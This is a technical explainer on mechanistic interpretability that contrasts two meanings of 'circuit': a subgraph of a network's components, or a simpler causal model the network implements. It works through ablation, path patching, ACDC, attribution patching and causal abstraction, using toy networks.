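# Two meanings of "circuit" in neural network interpretability: a part of the network, or a simpler causal model that it implements

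## What researchers call a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of the work goes into finding *circuits*. Loosely, a circuit is the mechanism inside a network that produces one particular behaviour, such as detecting a curve in an image or continuing a repeated phrase. Researchers agree on this loose definition, but when they are more exact, they use the word to mean either a part of the network or a simpler causal model that the network implements.

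Suppose a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) receives the sequence A B A B A. Many such models predict B, and researchers have traced much of that prediction to pairs of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. An earlier head marks each position with the item just before it. A later head, the *induction head*, uses those marks to find the item that followed a previous A, and raises that item's score as the next prediction. "The circuit for this task" may mean the two heads and the connection between them, which can be located in the weights of a specific model. It may also mean the procedure the heads carry out, which is to find an earlier copy of the current item and predict whatever came after it. Different components, or a few lines of Python, could carry out the same procedure.

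Researchers use "circuit" to mean either a subset of the network's components and connections (the *subgraph reading*) or a simpler causal model that the network implements, an algorithm with its own variables (the *abstraction reading*). Many papers switch between the two, often harmlessly, because a researcher who has found the heads usually has some idea of the procedure too. But evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other. Showing that two heads suffice for a prediction does not establish what they compute, and a description of the procedure may be correct even if the network's parts don't divide up the way the description does.

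### The network as a graph

Most circuit work on language concerns *transformers*, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately). The vector at each position, as it passes through the layers, is called the *residual stream*. Every head and every MLP computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token that might come next. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the *activations*, the values that the internal parts take, differ from one input to the next.

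Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the initial vector for each token, Attn_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and MLP_k is what that layer's MLP adds. The attention term is a sum over heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is easy to miss, because efficient code stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. This gives the same result as computing each head's contribution separately and adding them up.

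The input to any component is the sum of the initial vectors and everything that earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a *computational graph*, with a node for each component and a directed edge wherever one component can receive another's output. A transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If every component connects to every component that comes after it, the graph has 156 nodes and 11,298 edges, not counting connections from the input or to the output. Because each edge corresponds to one term in a sum, a researcher can change what head X receives from head Y without changing anything else X receives.

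Researchers usually treat heads and MLPs as the nodes, but they can choose others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternatives: single neurons, groups of neurons, whole layers, or directions in activation space that don't line up with any neuron. Finding such a direction requires an extra step, such as training a classifier or a second network on the activations. The same model therefore has many computational graphs, and a subgraph is defined relative to the one the researcher chose.

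### Changing a running network

A component can be active during a task without contributing anything to it. To find out which components matter, researchers run the model, overwrite an activation partway through, and see how this affects the output. The *adding network* is an invented example small enough to compute by hand. It has three hidden units, one output, and three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, which are digits from 0 to 9.

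- h1 = x1 + x2 + x3
- h2 = x1 + x2 − x3
- h3 = max(0, x1 − 10)
- y = 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 + h3

When the inputs are digits, the output y equals x1 + x2 + 2·x3. The first two inputs each reach y with weight 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and x3 reaches it with weight 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. On the input (1, 2, 3), h1 is 6, h2 and h3 are 0, and y is 9. The unit h3 is nonzero only when x1 exceeds 10, which no digit does. On (12, 0, 0), which is outside the intended range, h1 and h2 are 12, h3 is 2, and y is 14, while the formula gives 12.

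*Ablation* means replacing a component's output, or what travels along one edge, with some other value. Researchers commonly take that value from one of three places. Zero ablation puts in a zero, mean ablation puts in the component's average over many inputs, and resample ablation puts in the value that the component takes on a different input. To measure the result, Mueller and colleagues use the *indirect effect*, a quantity from the statistics of causation:

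IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

In this formula, m is a measure of the output, z is the component under study, z₁ is its natural value on input x, and z₂ is the replacement. The "do" marks a value that the researcher sets directly. The following results come from applying each kind of ablation to h1 in the adding network on the input (1, 2, 3), with y as the measure.

| What happens to h1 | Value of h1 | Output y | Indirect effect |
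|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mean ablation (average over all digit inputs) | 13.5 | 20.25 | −11.25 |
| Value taken from the input (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 22.5 | −13.5 |

The same unit on the same input gets three different scores, which don't all have the same sign. For h3, the choice of ablation makes no difference because its value is zero on every digit input. Its average is therefore zero too, and all three ablations leave y at 9. A researcher who tested only on digits would conclude that h3 does nothing, which is true for digits but not for 12.

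The last row of the table is also an example of an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of a running model to the value that part takes on another input. The more common name is activation patching, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms. The technique is informative because the other input can be chosen to differ from the original in only one respect, so that any change in the output must come from that difference.

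The earlier input (1, 2, 3) can be compared with (1, 2, 4), which differs only in x3. On the second input, h1 is 7, h2 is −1 and y is 11. Running the network on (1, 2, 3) with only h1 set to 7 gives 10.5. Setting only h2 to −1 gives 9.5, and setting both gives 11. Raising x3 by one therefore raises the output by 2, from 9 to 11, with 1.5 of the increase passing through h1 and 0.5 through h2. The logic is the same for a transformer, but the arithmetic is much longer. Path patching refines this method by swapping in the new values only along chosen edges.

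### Causal models

Algorithms also need a definition that allows interventions, and a *causal model* provides one. It is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm this way, as a deterministic causal model whose arrows form no loops. Running the algorithm means computing the variables in order, from inputs to output. Intervening means setting one variable to the value it would have had on another input, then computing everything downstream as usual.

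A causal model of what the adding network does on digits has one intermediate variable, S = X1 + X2, and the output Y = S + 2·X3. On (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and Y is 9. If S is instead set to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), Y becomes 15.

A rival model has the intermediate variable T = X2 + 2·X3 and the output Y = X1 + T. It gives the same output as the S model on every input, so only intervening on the intermediate variables can distinguish them. When X1 = 1, setting T to 17, its value on (4, 5, 6), changes Y to 18. This differs from the result of intervening on S, but neither result is a mistake, because the two models compute the same sum in different ways.

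A neural network also satisfies the definition. Its activations are the variables, and its weights and activation functions determine each activation from earlier ones. Mueller and colleagues treat the computational graph as the full causal graph of the network. They add that a graph of that size explains very little to a human reader, so researchers usually look for a smaller causal graph that keeps what matters. They nearly equate "algorithm" with a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise.

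I suspect a good deal of the confusion about circuits starts here.

A selected piece of the network and a high-level algorithm are both graphs of variables and arrows, but the variables in the piece are activations of the network, and those in the algorithm need not be. For example, the S model has a variable for x1 + x2, although no hidden unit in the adding network holds that sum. To claim that the network implements the S model, a researcher has to supply an *alignment*, a map from each high-level variable to some part or direction of the network's activity, and then show that interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects. This relation is called causal abstraction.

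### How the word came to cover both

Researchers have used "circuit" in both senses from the start. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, made up of features and the weighted edges between them. A feature here is a neuron or combination of neurons that responds to something people can name, such as a curve. The same essay also describes circuits as "meaningful algorithms" that people can read off the weights.

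Their main example shows why both descriptions seemed natural. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at a given angle, and these take input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights between a simple detector and a later one of similar orientation are arranged in the shape of the curve. The later neuron in effect detects, at each point along the curve, a short piece running in the right direction. They then set the weights of a new set of detectors by hand, following that description, and report that these closely mimic the originals. The neurons and weights are a subgraph, and the description they followed to rebuild the detectors is an algorithm. Olah and colleagues also borrowed the term *circuit motif* from systems biology for patterns that recur in different places, such as detecting left-facing and right-facing dog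 heads separately and then merging the two. A motif can't be a particular set of neurons, because different neurons can share it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. They add that several of the researchers then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and in 2021 turned from images to language.

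Elhage and colleagues used "circuit" in a slightly different sense when they studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, each head's behaviour is described by two matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit determines how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token. The OV circuit determines how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. Both are paths through the weights, so they fit the subgraph reading. They can also predict real mistakes. If a single head raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", not which next tokens it favours.

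With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, though, one OV matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights, in that no algorithmic mystery remains but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. They knew every part and connection but still had no short description of the model. They compared a model to a computer program running an algorithm only when it had two layers, which let one head build on another's output.

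Later definitions use the graph vocabulary more formally. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* is a course page on the best-known language-model circuit, which lets GPT-2 small pick the right name at the end of a sentence. It presents the model as a graph M and a circuit as a subgraph of M responsible for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit in nearly the same terms, with nodes that may be components or features. They add that the subgraph can "serve as a description of the underlying mechanism", where a mechanism is the organisation of activations and transformations that produces a behaviour. But readers who don't already know what each head does learn little more from a list of heads and edges than which parts are involved.

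Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some causal researchers favour a stricter standard, under which an explanation should cover the complete causal pathway from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would not meet this standard, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises A B A B A as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B.

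Other recent work distinguishes a circuit from a mechanistic explanation. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of the computational graph that can reproduce the model's input-output behaviour by itself, and a mechanistic explanation as a symbolic algorithm that humans can understand. It refers to a formal definition of "circuit" but not of "mechanistic explanation". *Unboxing the Black Box* combines the two meanings of "circuit" by saying that circuit discovery looks for causal graphs, which it describes as subnetworks of neurons and connections that encode specific functions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "circuit" for an understandable computational graph, and describes the field's ambition as finding the algorithm that the important components jointly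 implement.

Treating the two meanings of "circuit" as the same is safe if the network's parts correspond to the algorithm's steps. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that different parts of a network learn different steps of an algorithm. But they warn that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers, since a single neuron or head often serves several unrelated purposes.

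The two meanings also appear in a question on the forum LessWrong, *what is a circuit in interpretability*. The user first gave the standard definition, a subgraph that implements a specific computation, and said that people find circuits by picking out components that correlate with a task, then ablating them to see whether performance depends on them. The user then suggested "a different way of understanding circuits", as sequences of operations on features, and asked how crisp circuits are in toy examples and in real networks. The only respondent pointed to ACDC, an automated method for finding subgraphs, and answered "Generally, not crisp", but did not settle which definition is right.

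## The circuit as a subgraph of the network

A circuit in the subgraph sense can be defined exactly using only the network and a rule for ablating parts of it. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) writes the network's computational graph as G = (N, E), with nodes N and edges E. A circuit is then C = (N_C, E_C), where N_C is a subset of N and E_C is a subset of E. The model must also keep its behaviour on a chosen dataset when a researcher ablates every node and edge outside C. Without this condition, any selection of parts would count as a circuit.

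It helps to think of a circuit as something one can run. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper defines a function C(x) for each circuit C, computed by running the whole model on x with everything outside C "knocked out" and reading off the logits. The knockouts use mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. An ablated head therefore still passes along whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name stands at this position, but it no longer carries any information about which name appeared twice.

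*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) equivalently describes a circuit as a list of ones and zeros, with an entry for each edge. A one means the edge carries its normal value, and a zero means it carries the value it would have on a different, "corrupted" input.

Whether C is the circuit for a task therefore depends on the graph, the inputs, the measure of behaviour, the replacement values and how much deviation the researcher accepts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) treats the dataset as part of the behaviour, since an approximation that is accurate on one dataset may fail on another.

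The full network passes this test trivially, because nothing is left to ablate, so researchers look for a small C, ideally the smallest that stays within the tolerance. Checking every edge set is feasible only for toy networks. The adding network from the previous section has ten edges, which give 1,024 possible edge sets. The graph of a 12-layer transformer with 11,298 edges has 2 to the power 11,298, a number with more than 3,400 digits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that the exact search is known to be intractable. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, and they differ mainly in how they decide which edges to keep.

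### Path patching

Suppose a researcher replaces the output of one attention head with its value on another input, and the model's answer changes. This shows that the head matters, but not how, because every later component can read its output from the residual stream. The head might affect the logits directly or change what a later head attends to, and researchers can use path patching to test these routes separately.

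The version of path patching that Wang and colleagues introduced requires one attention head as the *sender*, a set of *receivers*, and two inputs, an original and a new one. A receiver can be the final state of the residual stream or one of the three inputs of a later head: its query and key, which together determine where the head attends, or its value, which determines what it copies from there. The original input might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the new one the same sentence with three unrelated names.

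1. Run the model on both inputs and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the original input again, but give the sender the output it had on the new input. Freeze every other head, meaning that its output stays at the value stored for the original input. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute.
3. During that run, record the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run the model on the original input once more with nothing frozen and the sender back to normal. Set only the receivers to their recorded values, and let everything after them compute as usual.
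5. Compare the logit difference (the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one) with that of the untouched model.

Wang and colleagues average the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The freezing in step 2 isolates the route. Normally, a change in the sender could also reach a receiver through a third head, but a frozen head can't react to the change. MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" effect includes anything that travels from sender to receiver through MLPs. Wang and colleagues chose to count these effects as direct because their study concentrated on attention heads.

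Researchers apply the method from the output back towards the input. They first make the final residual stream the receiver and test each head as sender, which identifies the heads that write the answer into the stream. Those heads become the receivers in the next round, and so on.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised this to any set of paths, using a neat piece of bookkeeping. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

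G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times on the right-hand side, once for each path from input to output. Give each occurrence its own label:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose someone claims that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes. The only path that runs through both layers starts at x₃, so if the claim is true, replacing x₃ with a different input should not change the output, as long as the other three copies stay the same. Freezing is unnecessary because each path has its own copy of the input. Any claim that only certain paths matter can be tested the same way, by feeding the original input to those paths and another input to all the rest.

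Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They translated the usual account into paths: the induction heads get the current token and the token to be copied directly from the input, and get information about where to attend only through the earlier head of the pair. On their scale, 0% is the score of a claim that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means that the loss (the model's prediction error) is unchanged on every example. The usual account scored 28.2%. However, several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so information about the token there can also reach the induction heads through them. Allowing for those routes raised the score to 48.6%. The scale is strict because deviations in either direction lower the score, but even so, the usual account, written as a subgraph, left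 out most of what the heads were doing in that model.

### ACDC: testing every edge

Path patching by hand takes judgement and patience. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow common to studies of this kind. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and then run many patching experiments to remove the unnecessary parts. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the last step.

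A person still has to supply the graph G, prompts that show the behaviour, a matching corrupted prompt for each one, a metric and a threshold τ. The standard metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the next-token predictions of the full model with those of the subgraph. The algorithm runs like this:

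1. Start with H, the current subgraph, equal to the whole graph G.
2. Order the nodes from output to input, and take the first.
3. For each edge coming into that node, temporarily remove it from H, so that it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Earlier deletions stay in force.
4. If this increases the divergence from the full model by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
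5. Move to the next node, and stop when none are left. The circuit is whatever remains of H.

The adding network (h1 = x1 + x2 + x3, h2 = x1 + x2 − x3, h3 = max(0, x1 − 10), y = 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 + h3) is small enough to work through by hand. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives y = 9, and the replacement values come from (4, 1, 0). Because the output is a single number, its distance from 9 can replace the KL divergence. Here τ is 0.1.

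| Edge tested | Normal value | Value from (4, 1, 0) | y after the swap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 → y | 0 | 0 | 9 | delete |
| h2 → y | 0 | 5 | 6.5 | keep |
| h1 → y | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | keep |
| x1 → h3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | delete |
| x1 → h2 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 | keep |
| x2 → h2 | 2 | 1 | 9.5 | keep |
| x3 → h2 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | keep |
| x1 → h1 | 1 | 4 | 13.5 | keep |
| x2 → h1 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | keep |
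| x3 → h1 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | keep |

The circuit contains eight of the ten edges and omits h3. For inputs made of digits, these eight edges reproduce the full network's output exactly.

On (12, 0, 0), the full network gives 14 but the subgraph gives 12, because the edge from h3 still carries the replacement value, 0. The algorithm made no mistake, since neither of the inputs it was run on activates h3. The circuit is for adding digits, but the list of edges doesn't include that condition.

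Running ACDC on (12, 0, 0) instead, with the same replacement input, doesn't fix the problem. ACDC now keeps both edges through h3, because removing either one changes the output from 14 to 12. But x3 is 0 in both inputs, so swapping its value changes nothing, and ACDC deletes both edges that carry it. The resulting circuit again has eight edges, and it leaves out x3, which the network counts twice. Patching can only detect information that differs between the two inputs, which is why circuit researchers put so much effort into choosing corrupted prompts.

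The result also depends on the threshold and the order in which ACDC tests the edges. With τ raised to 1 and the original pair of inputs, ACDC deletes x2 → h2, which raises the output to 9.5. Deleting the next edge into h2 lowers the output to 8, which is only half a unit further from the original 9, so ACDC deletes that edge too. If it tests the edges into h2 in the order x1, x2, x3, it keeps the edge from x1 and deletes the one from x3. In the opposite order, it keeps the edge from x3 and deletes the one from x1. Conmy and colleagues report one case in their experiments in which the order of the edges affected the result.

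### What ACDC recovered in 2023

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had already identified manually. One was the "Greater-Than" circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17, and researchers had traced this behavior to particular heads and late MLPs. Conmy and colleagues represented the model as a graph of about 32,000 edges. This graph is larger than the 11,298-edge graph because it gives each head separate query, key and value inputs and includes connections from the input and to the output. ACDC kept 68 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and together these edges covered all five types of component in the manually identified circuit.

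On several tasks, Conmy et al. (2023) scored each method by how well it separated the edges in the published circuit from all other edges, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scored 0.869 on IOI, Subnetwork Probing (a mask-learning method) scored 0.823, and a method that ranks heads by gradients scored 0.789. With the logit difference as the metric, ACDC fell to 0.589 and the gradient ranking scored highest, at 0.836.

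ACDC also tended to miss heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found such heads in the IOI circuit, but a search that rewards a high logit difference does not favor keeping them, and a search using KL divergence found them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the human-made circuits they used as the standard for comparison probably included some unnecessary edges and lacked some important ones. The results were good evidence that a program could take over a tedious part of the work, but weaker evidence that its output was the true circuit.

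### Faster searches for the same object

ACDC needs roughly one run of the model for each edge it tests, which is slow on a large graph. Sun counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, when each head has four nodes. *Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give every edge e the score

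score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

where L is the metric and the derivative says how fast L would change if the edge's normal value moved slightly. The score multiplies that rate by the full distance to the corrupted value, as though the rate stayed constant all the way. Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives together, yield scores for every edge at once. The researcher sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

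On the digit inputs above, the adding network is linear, so the estimates are exact. The edge from h1 to y scores (5 − 6) × 1.5 = −1.5, and the edge from h2 scores (5 − 0) × −0.5 = −2.5, matching the drops in the table. Keeping the top eight edges returns the same subgraph as ACDC. The estimates are inaccurate near the bend in h3. With (12, 0, 0) as the clean input, the edge from x1 to h3 scores (4 − 12) × 1 = −8, but patching it lowers the output by only 2. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs makes the derivative zero, so the edge scores 0, although patching it would raise the output by 2.

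Real models are quite nonlinear. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Yet EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks they tried. This is surprising, as they note, because ACDC measures the quantity that EAP approximates. Part of the explanation may be that EAP's ranking of edges can be useful even when the individual scores are inaccurate. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept worked better than EAP alone. KL divergence does not work as the metric for plain EAP, because it is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so every derivative there is zero and every score is too.

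A refinement called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages the derivative over several points between the corrupted and clean versions. In the adding network, h3 responds to x1 only when x1 is above 10, so it responds over a quarter of the range from 12 to 4. The average derivative over the whole range is 0.25, which gives the correct effect, 0.25 × (4 − 12) = −2.

Another approach is to learn a mask, which gives each component or edge a number between 0 and 1. This number sets the mix of its clean and corrupted values, from fully corrupted at 0 to fully clean at 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together while the model's weights stay fixed, using an objective that rewards outputs close to the full model's and penalises every number above zero. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1. Subnetwork Probing does this for components, and *edge pruning* does it for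 edges.

Adjusting everything together may have an advantage over scoring edges separately. Tan and colleagues show mathematically that when two edges feed the same component, the effect of changing one can depend on the other, so separate scores can't always capture how much the pair matters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, accordingly treats attribution rankings as proposals that researchers should check by intervening on the edges they keep.

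However the search works, the result is the same kind of object: a graph with some edges marked in and the rest marked out.

### Which methods lead

Much of the recent comparison of circuit-finding methods has used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report an open competition on it in which three teams entered eight methods. The benchmark has two scores. The CPR is higher for circuits whose parts push towards the right answer. The CMD measures how far a circuit's preference for the right answer is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

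In its strongest results, an ensemble ranked first on CPR. It averages the scores from three variants of attribution patching with those from edge pruning, which starts from attribution scores. For IOI in GPT-2 small it reached 2.43, against 1.85 for the best EAP-IG variant and 1.20 for plain EAP with the same kind of corrupted values. However, the ensemble was run on only two of the four models. The strongest entry on CMD changed how edges are selected rather than how they are scored. It resampled the training data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and chose the final set by solving an optimisation problem. Its scores for IOI were between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four models, against about 0.7 for a random choice of edges. Plain EAP-IG was nearly as good, also at 0.01 to 0.04, and clearly better on one task, multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where it scored 0.13 or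 0.14 against 0.45 for the more elaborate method.

In 2026 Tan and colleagues trained a single graph neural network (a network that takes graphs as input) to predict circuits for models it hadn't seen. They used artificial models built so that the correct circuit is known in advance. The network's median AUC over 16 test cases was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a learned-mask method that they adapted from another field and fitted to each case separately. Both were competitive with fresh runs of ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Subnetwork Probing, though Tan and colleagues say this doesn't show that their network is the strongest method, and artificial models may be easier than real ones.

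Gradient-based attribution, usually with some correction or combined with a learned mask, was the leading method in late 2025, and the 2026 results haven't clearly displaced it. However, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for running and comparing circuit-discovery methods, notes that switching the ablation used for scoring can reverse the order of the methods. The MIB figures all come from swapping in values from counterfactual inputs, so they are weak evidence of which method would do best under mean ablation.

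### What the list of edges leaves out

For the adding network, the search outputs only a list of eight arrows: three from the inputs into h1, three from the inputs into h2, and one each from h1 and h2 to y. Anyone with the weights can work out in a minute that these parts compute x1 + x2 + 2·x3, but the search's output doesn't include this function. The list also doesn't show whether the network's intermediate values are better described by the model that first forms x1 + x2 or the one that first forms x2 + 2·x3. Working these things out takes much longer for a circuit of 68 edges, where each edge carries a vector of several hundred numbers.

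Researchers who build these methods mostly acknowledge that finding a subgraph does not explain what its parts compute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that localisation "does not consider what computations" the selected parts perform. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how language models handle different languages, notes that path patching alone only identifies the important heads. In the ACDC workflow, the researcher proposes and tests what each node does after the subgraph has been found. Sun calls the search for a small subgraph "circuit discovery" and reserves "mechanistic interpretability" for explaining its parts.

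According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), finding a circuit's parts is increasingly automated, but explaining them still largely needs people. The paper presents what it calls the first benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits.

Leaving out the explanation also has advantages. Researchers can start the search without a theory of the algorithm, so the result can contradict their expectations. Conmy and colleagues mention a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she", in which ACDC found a path through token positions that the researchers hadn't thought important. A subgraph also rules out some explanations. Any account of how the adding network handles digits is wrong if it gives h3 a role.

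Finding the subgraph can rule out accounts of how the network does a task, but it doesn't supply one. The labels on a published circuit diagram come from further experiments. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write the answer in the IOI task. They named these heads Name Mover Heads only after examining where the heads attend and testing whether their weights copy whatever name they attend to.

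## The circuit as a high-level causal model

On the abstraction reading, a circuit is an algorithm that the network implements. Whereas a subgraph search starts from the network, here the researcher starts with a short causal model, such as "add the first two digits, then add twice the third", and checks whether the network computes its answer that way. Matching outputs alone can't show this, so the researcher also makes corresponding changes to intermediate values in the causal model and the network and checks whether their outputs still agree.

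*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind this test. A simple algorithm is easier to understand than a network's weights, but it may have no connection to what happens inside the network. The theory gives an exact condition for when the two are connected.

### Intervening and translating

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Two maps connect them. The map τ (tau) takes a complete state of L, meaning a value for every variable, to a state of H. The map ω (omega) takes an intervention on L to an intervention on H. Then H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

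τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it finish, and translates the result into H's terms. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs H. Both must give the same state. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so H fails if it doesn't match the network's ordinary outputs.

In the adding network, h1 = x1 + x2 + x3, h2 = x1 + x2 − x3, h3 = max(0, x1 − 10), and y = 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 + h3. Let H be the S model, with S = X1 + X2 and Y = S + 2·X3. The x3 terms cancel in the average (h1 + h2)/2, which equals x1 + x2, while half the difference, (h1 − h2)/2, equals x3. The map τ therefore copies the inputs and output to H, sets S to the average of h1 and h2, and discards everything else.

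The network runs on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and the new values come from a source input, (4, 1, 0). S is 3 on the base and 5 on the source, and half the difference between h1 and h2 is 3 on the base. To change only S, the researcher keeps half the difference at 3 and moves the average of h1 and h2 to 5, which makes h1 = 5 + 3 = 8 and h2 = 5 − 3 = 2. The network then outputs 1.5·8 − 0.5·2 = 11. Running H on (1, 2, 3) with S set to 5 also gives 5 + 6 = 11. The other obvious swaps don't give the network an output of 11.

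| Values copied from (4, 1, 0) | h1 | h2 | Network's output | H with S set to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | 8 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| The unit h1 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 11 |
| The unit h2 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Both units | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The output of 7.5 doesn't fit any value of S, because H gives S + 6 on this base and two digits can't add up to 1.5. Copying h1 lowers both the average of the two units and half their difference from 3 to 2.5, so in H's terms it changes S and the contribution of x3 at the same time. Geiger and colleagues let τ and ω be partial maps, so an intervention like this one, which has no counterpart in H, falls outside the claim.

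The same reasoning applies to the S model's rival, which has T = X2 + 2·X3 and Y = X1 + T. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both put the hidden layer in the state (6, 0, 0), but T is 8 on the first and 7 on the second, so no function of the hidden layer can give the correct T for both. The network has already combined x1 and x2 there, but computing T requires x2 separately. The intervention test thus rules out the rival, whereas ACDC's list of edges left both models open.

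### Assigning groups of units to variables

The definition so far puts few limits on τ, and *constructive abstraction* adds one. The researcher divides the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each high-level variable and one for the variables that H ignores. Each high-level variable has a map that computes its value from the values of the low-level variables in its group. The groups and maps together make up the alignment, and they determine τ and ω.

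A network from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows why a variable may need a group. The task has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the pairs (x1, x2) and (x3, x4) are alike, in that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. The algorithm sets B1 to 1 if x1 = x2, sets B2 to 1 if x3 = x4, and outputs C = 1 if B1 = B2. The first hidden layer of the network has two units for each pair:

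- p1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and p2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- q1 = max(0, x3 − x4) and q2 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The sum p = p1 + p2 is 1 if the first pair is unequal and 0 otherwise, and q = q1 + q2 is the same for the second pair. A second hidden layer combines them so that the output is y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99·p − 0.99·q), which is 0.01 when exactly one pair is unequal and 0 otherwise. The alignment maps {p1, p2} to B1, which is 1 when p1 = p2, and {q1, q2} to B2 in the same way. It maps y to C, which is 1 when y is 0, and leaves the second hidden layer unassigned.

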